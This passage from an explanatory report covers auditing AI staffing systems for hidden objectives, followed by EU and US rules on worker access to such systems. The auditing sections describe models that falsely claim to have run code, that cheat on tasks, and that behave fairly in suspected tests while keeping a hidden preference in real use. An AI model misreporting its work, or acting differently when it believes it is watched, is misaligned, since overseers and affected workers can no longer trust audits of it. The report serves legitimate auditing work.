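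They then tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Another team's large automated search had found prompts that led to these false claims, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At $p=5\%$, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, which agrees with the search. Kane and colleagues have not tested the method in a realistic audit, and it works only if the auditor can guess the behaviour. Having to guess is less of a problem in staffing, where an auditor could try forty divisions one after another.

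### An audit of the staffing model

None of these experiments involved staffing, so an auditor who suspects that the vendor's model favours some division would have to adapt them. The auditor should ask the vendor for the exact version in use and its base model, with next-word scores and preferably the parameters for both. The auditor should also ask for the fine-tuning data, an account of what the training rewarded, the standing instructions, and permission to fine-tune copies. The company can supply the records of actual assignments.

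The training data is a sensible place to start, given how much it mattered in the auditing game. The auditor can check whether analytics received stronger engineers in past placements than their match scores would explain, since a search for documents about favouring analytics will probably find nothing. If it did, the model may have copied an old pattern. The result would help to establish whether someone chose the objective, a proxy introduced it, or it arose unprompted in training.

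Next, the auditor can write pairs of openings with equivalent descriptions, randomly label one of each pair "analytics" and the other "payments", and ask both the base model and the fine-tuned model which opening an engineer should fill. If the base model chooses the analytics label 51% of the time and the fine-tuned model chooses it 60% of the time, fine-tuning has added 9 percentage points. With about 480 independent cases per model, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level.

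The comparison with the base model matters because any language model may associate analytics with Python and send Python programmers there for that reason. The auditor should also repeat the test with other division names. If the model shows a similar gap between payments and archive, the result is weak evidence about analytics in particular. If the auditor tests all forty divisions, about two will probably look unusual by chance, so any finding needs confirmation on new cases.

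Restricted fine-tuning can provide a separate check. The auditor trains one copy of the staffing model to favour analytics blatantly, another to favour payments and a third to favour archive, then does the same with the base model. If $R$ is 0.7 for analytics in the staffing model and about 0.1 everywhere else, the staffing model probably had a head start in learning to favour analytics. But it may just have seen more records from analytics, so the auditor can train another copy to avoid analytics. If that copy learns equally fast, the head start reflects familiarity rather than favouritism.

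With access to activations, the auditor can also look for features that are active when analytics wins and switch them off. If the 9-point gap disappears while the model still matches engineers to jobs by skill, those features are probably part of the cause.

The case against the model would be strong if changing the label alone changed its recommendations, the effect appeared only after fine-tuning, other divisions got no similar advantage, and the actual assignments favored the same division. The auditor would still have to rule out a declared reason, such as a published decision to expand analytics. An admission by the model would justify further investigation but wouldn't be proof, because models readily produced admissions of invented misconduct when researchers altered their activations.

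A clean report is harder to interpret. Suppose the auditor first puts the chance that the model has a hidden preference at 10%, and the audit never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds 58% of hidden preferences, the best average in AuditBench, a clean report lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, the average for the hardest models, the chance is still about 8%.

The company can estimate which figure applies by running a small auditing game of its own. One group secretly trains a copy of the staffing model to favour archive, and the auditors examine that copy along with the real model without knowing which is which. If they miss the planted preference, their clean report on the real model is weak evidence that it has no hidden preference. If they find it, they have shown they can detect at least one preference of that kind, though an accidental one might be harder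 to spot.

### When the model suspects a test

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A staffing model that suspects an audit might treat every division fairly in staged queries and keep favouring analytics in real ones.

Models seem to differ in how much their behaviour changes when they suspect they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task they could cheat on, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative.

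*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a staged query can also make a model look worse than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

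Paired openings, like paired profiles, could reveal to the model that it is being tested, so a better version would replay real requests from past months and change only the name of the division. The UK AI Security Institute has taken a similar approach with a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings. Some comparisons avoid the problem almost entirely. Subtracting one set of parameters from another involves no questions, and next-word scores can be measured on ordinary web text, which contains little to suggest a staffing audit.

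The auditor can also measure how signs of an audit affect the model's choices by adding a line to a random half of the requests saying that they are part of an audit of fairness between divisions. If the preference for analytics shrinks in that half, the other requests are a better guide to how the model behaves in use. The line might make any model more even-handed, so the auditor should do the same with the base model's requests.

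## Who can demand information or an independent audit

To check a matchmaker's objective, an auditor needs the objective and its weights, a list of the fields the system reads, records of past assignments and of the changes people made by hand, and a copy of the system to test. Ines's company and its vendor may agree to supply all of this. If they refuse, what a worker can demand depends on where that person works and on what terms.

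| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Ordinary employee | Volunteer reviewer | Platform worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German works-council law | In force | Where there is a council | No | If employed, where there is a council |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, duties for allocating tasks | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
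| New York City's bias-audit law | In force | For hiring and promotion | No | Rarely |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI rules | In force | Yes | No | If legally an employee |

### Requests for personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Britain has a similar law, which the Uber drivers used to get their trip records. The right doesn't depend on a job contract, so a volunteer who reviews for a European conference has it too. Ines could ask for her skills list, her match scores and any flag marking her as likely to leave. She couldn't get Tomas's scores this way, so she couldn't tell whether another assignment had a higher total.

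The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes on its own if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows them, the person can generally have a human review the decision, contest it, and ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. A courier whose account the software has closed has a strong claim, while a reviewer who gets a dull paper has hardly any. Ines's claim is weaker than the courier's, because a year in archive may not count as a serious effect and her company can say that a manager made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened the company's argument about the manager in 2023, when it ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. If the head of archive always takes whoever is at the top of the list, Ines could argue that the list was the decision.

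### What a works council can ask

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in dealings with management. EU law requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult employees' representatives before making decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Some countries go further. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. It also needs agreement on guidelines for choosing whom to transfer, including guidelines that an AI system helps to produce. When a council has to assess AI, German law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the employer can't refuse to pay for one by arguing that the council could manage alone.

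These laws don't require the company to tell the council the value of $w$. But a council that can withhold its agreement can do so until the company provides the weight, a list of fields and a test copy. Its bargaining power is greatest before the system starts. If the company later adds a line to the prompt about filling archive, it may not treat this as a new system, so a careful council would get the company to agree in advance to report changes to the prompt. Ines can't use any of these powers herself, and many workplaces have no council.

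### Platform workers' right to the weights

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, comes closest to requiring that workers be told what the software optimizes for. A platform must tell them what kinds of decisions its software makes or supports, what categories of data it uses, and the main parameters and their relative importance. It must give workers a short version of this information by their first working day and a detailed one on request. It must give their representatives the detailed version before introducing the system or making changes that affect working conditions. Under these rules, Foodinho would have had to tell its couriers in Florence that orders delivered counted for more than customers' ratings.

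The information is still the platform's own account. "Main parameters" leaves room to omit small ones, and a company that secretly favours an affiliated fleet could leave that preference off the list. The directive therefore adds several ways to check. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions, including those on working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives taking part. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision the software made or supported. If they request a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Courts can order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence in its control, which could include override records or a copy of the software for testing.

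Platforms must also provide a private channel for workers to contact each other, and may not monitor it. Couriers could use it to pool their results, which is sometimes the only way to prove that an operator broke its own rule.

Self-employed workers have fewer rights under the directive. They have the right to know the main parameters, but the rules on consulting representatives and paying for the representatives' expert apply only to workers with an employment relationship. Some self-employed people also have no right to a review, because EU law classes them as business users. The directive covers only paid work, so volunteer reviewers have no rights under it. It also doesn't apply to Ines, because her employer isn't a platform that organises work at a customer's request.

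Governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted three of the four: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other countries were still debating bills. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside those three. In Germany, the upper chamber of parliament was still asking the government for a draft that autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

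The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. A courier in Milan can now ask for the weights under the new rules, but a courier in Berlin still has to rely on the GDPR.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will cover ordinary employees. It imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it lists as *high-risk*, including allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A match score that a model computes from Ines's past projects and reviews fits this description. A rota program that uses only people's availability probably doesn't. The Act probably also excludes a simple formula with weights that people set by hand, because it applies only to software that counts as AI.

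The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and several other areas (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then will be subject to the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 (the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A vendor that releases its staffing model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, depending largely on whether regulators treat a routine update to a language model as a substantial modification.

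Once the duties apply, Ines's company will have to tell her and any employee representatives before it uses such a system at work. It will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Her posting lasts a year, so the company could delete the log of her assignment before she finishes. The Act's right to an explanation covers the system's role in a serious decision and the main elements of that decision, but not the weights.

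Regulators get much more information than employees do, including technical documentation and logs. For employment systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance without an outside auditor. Under the amendment, the European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model they run on. The office's powers include on-site inspections, according to Orrick. A staffing assistant sold by the company that developed its language model would fall under that office.

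### New York's compulsory audits

Unlike any of the European rules, New York City's Local Law 144 requires ordinary employers to have an independent audit. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

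New York City's audit law doesn't cover most of what a matchmaker does. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, explains that the law applies only when a tool assesses someone for promotion or for a job they have applied for, not when it searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply. If Ines's company were in New York, it would need an audit for software that ranks her for promotion, but not for software that assigns her to archiving at the same grade. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 people who work with the audits, reports that one local coalition opposed the law because it left out tools for assigning and disciplining workers.

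The auditor calculates what share of each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two the tool selects or scores above the median. The *impact ratio* is a group's share divided by the highest share of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law only requires employers to publish the ratios. Other laws determine whether employers have to act on them.

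These numbers measure disparities between groups and reveal almost nothing about the system's objective. A system that rejected everyone flagged as "likely to leave" would still get a perfect ratio of 1 if it accepted 40% of men and 40% of women. The notice to candidates is slightly more informative because it must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, but it doesn't have to give their weights.

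### How many employers complied, and what they published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after enforcement began, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two companies can use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, and an outsider can't check either one. Even in publishing its *Independent bias audit*, which uses 95,715 application records from 2025 and 2026, PwC reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its tool.

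According to *Auditing Work*, the definition also excludes weights that people set by hand, even deliberately discriminatory ones. The law would therefore not cover an executive's secret bonus for one team, even if it covered project assignments.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. None was only about promotion. Three quarters of the reports used real applicants' data, but employers may pool their data with other employers', so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the company that published the report. This matters because companies set different cut-offs for the same tool. Another 16% used test data. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so that audit's ratios didn't measure the tool.

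Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, and the city doesn't allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Suppose a tool assessed $n$ known members of a group and selected $s$ of them, and another $m$ applicants didn't state their group. If all $m$ belonged to this one, its true selection rate would lie between

$$\frac{s}{n+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+m}{n+m}.$$

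For example, if the tool selected 45 of 100 women and half of the men, the published ratio would be 0.9. With another 50 applicants of unknown sex, the rate for women could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.6 to 1.27. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, and the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the same mix among unknown applicants as among known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

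The city has done little to improve compliance. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

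### State laws that reach assignment

Illinois law covers more decisions than New York City's. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The Act covers selection for training and the terms and conditions of employment, so it can apply to an assignment that determines whether Ines learns Python. She would learn from the notice that her company used AI, but not what the company was trying to achieve with it. The ban wouldn't help her if the system disadvantaged her because the company wanted to keep her in archive, rather than because of her sex or another protected trait.

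California's civil-rights regulations have applied discrimination law to automated employment decisions since October 2025. They also require employers to keep the related data for four years, so an investigator can examine it later. The state's privacy regulations go further and explicitly cover decisions about allocating work. From 1 January 2027, they are due to give employees of larger businesses a right to ask about the logic behind a result, with an exception for trade secrets.

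Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law before the original took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* tells employers to check tools used for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management. That list doesn't include project assignment, though the law might cover an assignment that determines someone's bonus. People can have wrong information corrected and in some cases get a human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as the privacy group EPIC points out. The law covers decisions in seven areas, including education and employment, but unpaid reviewing probably falls outside all of them.

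### Trade secrets and the choice of auditor

Vendors object that disclosure would give away their product. This objection has obstructed even New York's compulsory audits, because the law binds the employer but the vendor often holds the data. In *Auditing Work*, auditors say that non-disclosure agreements kept data from them, and one reports having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it. A company can avoid this problem by writing audit access into the contract before it buys.

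The trade-secret objection is strongest for source code and model parameters. It is weaker for the objective, since a competitor would gain little from learning that Ines's company counts a first choice as three points. A confidential auditor can examine the rest of the system and publish only the conclusions. Some auditors already work through controlled connections that give them only the relevant data. Courts can protect secrets too. In a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much of it the person requesting it may see.

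The reliability of a confidential audit depends on the auditor, because nobody else can check the work. New York bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. One auditor in *Auditing Work* said it would be easy to pick data "that would give stellar results", but denied ever doing so. The Platform Work Directive has a better arrangement, in which workers' representatives choose the expert and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays, as long as the cost is proportionate.

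### Gaming, privacy and cost

Publishing the weight on workers' wishes would make it easier for Ana to see when a false ranking would get her a better project. But some gaming is harmless. If couriers learn that turning up for booked shifts improves their score, more will turn up, which is what the company wants. Where gaming would do harm, the company can choose a rule that withstands it, such as deferred acceptance with the workers proposing. AAAI published its formula for bids and used a lottery to limit what colluders could gain. A company has a better case for keeping its methods of catching cheats secret, and an auditor can still inspect them.

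Colleagues' privacy is a more serious obstacle for employees who want to check a result themselves. To confirm that archive was the best place for her, Ines would need Tomas's scores and preferences, and he may not want her to know that he scored 0.3 for archive. The company can give everyone the weights, give each person only their own scores, and let an auditor bound to secrecy recompute the whole assignment. In a small team, if Ana knows the weights and most of the scores, she may still be able to work out roughly how well Ben did from who got project X. In such teams, the company should give the exact weights to the auditor or the works council and tell staff only which goals count most.

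Checking for bias creates a privacy problem because it requires data on ethnicity, health or other sensitive traits. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act widens companies' right to use such data to detect and correct bias, but doesn't oblige them to look for it. The use must be strictly necessary, with limits on access, sharing and storage.

Small employers can fairly object to the cost of an audit, and sharing one among a vendor's clients would reduce that cost. But New York's pooled audits show that sharing misses differences between clients, since each has its own cut-offs and, with a language model, its own prompt. A shared audit could test the vendor's model once, and each client could pay for a shorter check of its own settings. Large employers may have another reason to avoid an audit. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine in New York at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination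 case can cost much more, so a company that fears a bad result may prefer to skip the audit and risk the fine.

Keeping records costs much less than a full audit. Even a small company can have its software save the weights, the prompt, the scores and every manual change each time it assigns people. If Ines complains a year later, an auditor can rerun the assignment that sent her to archive.
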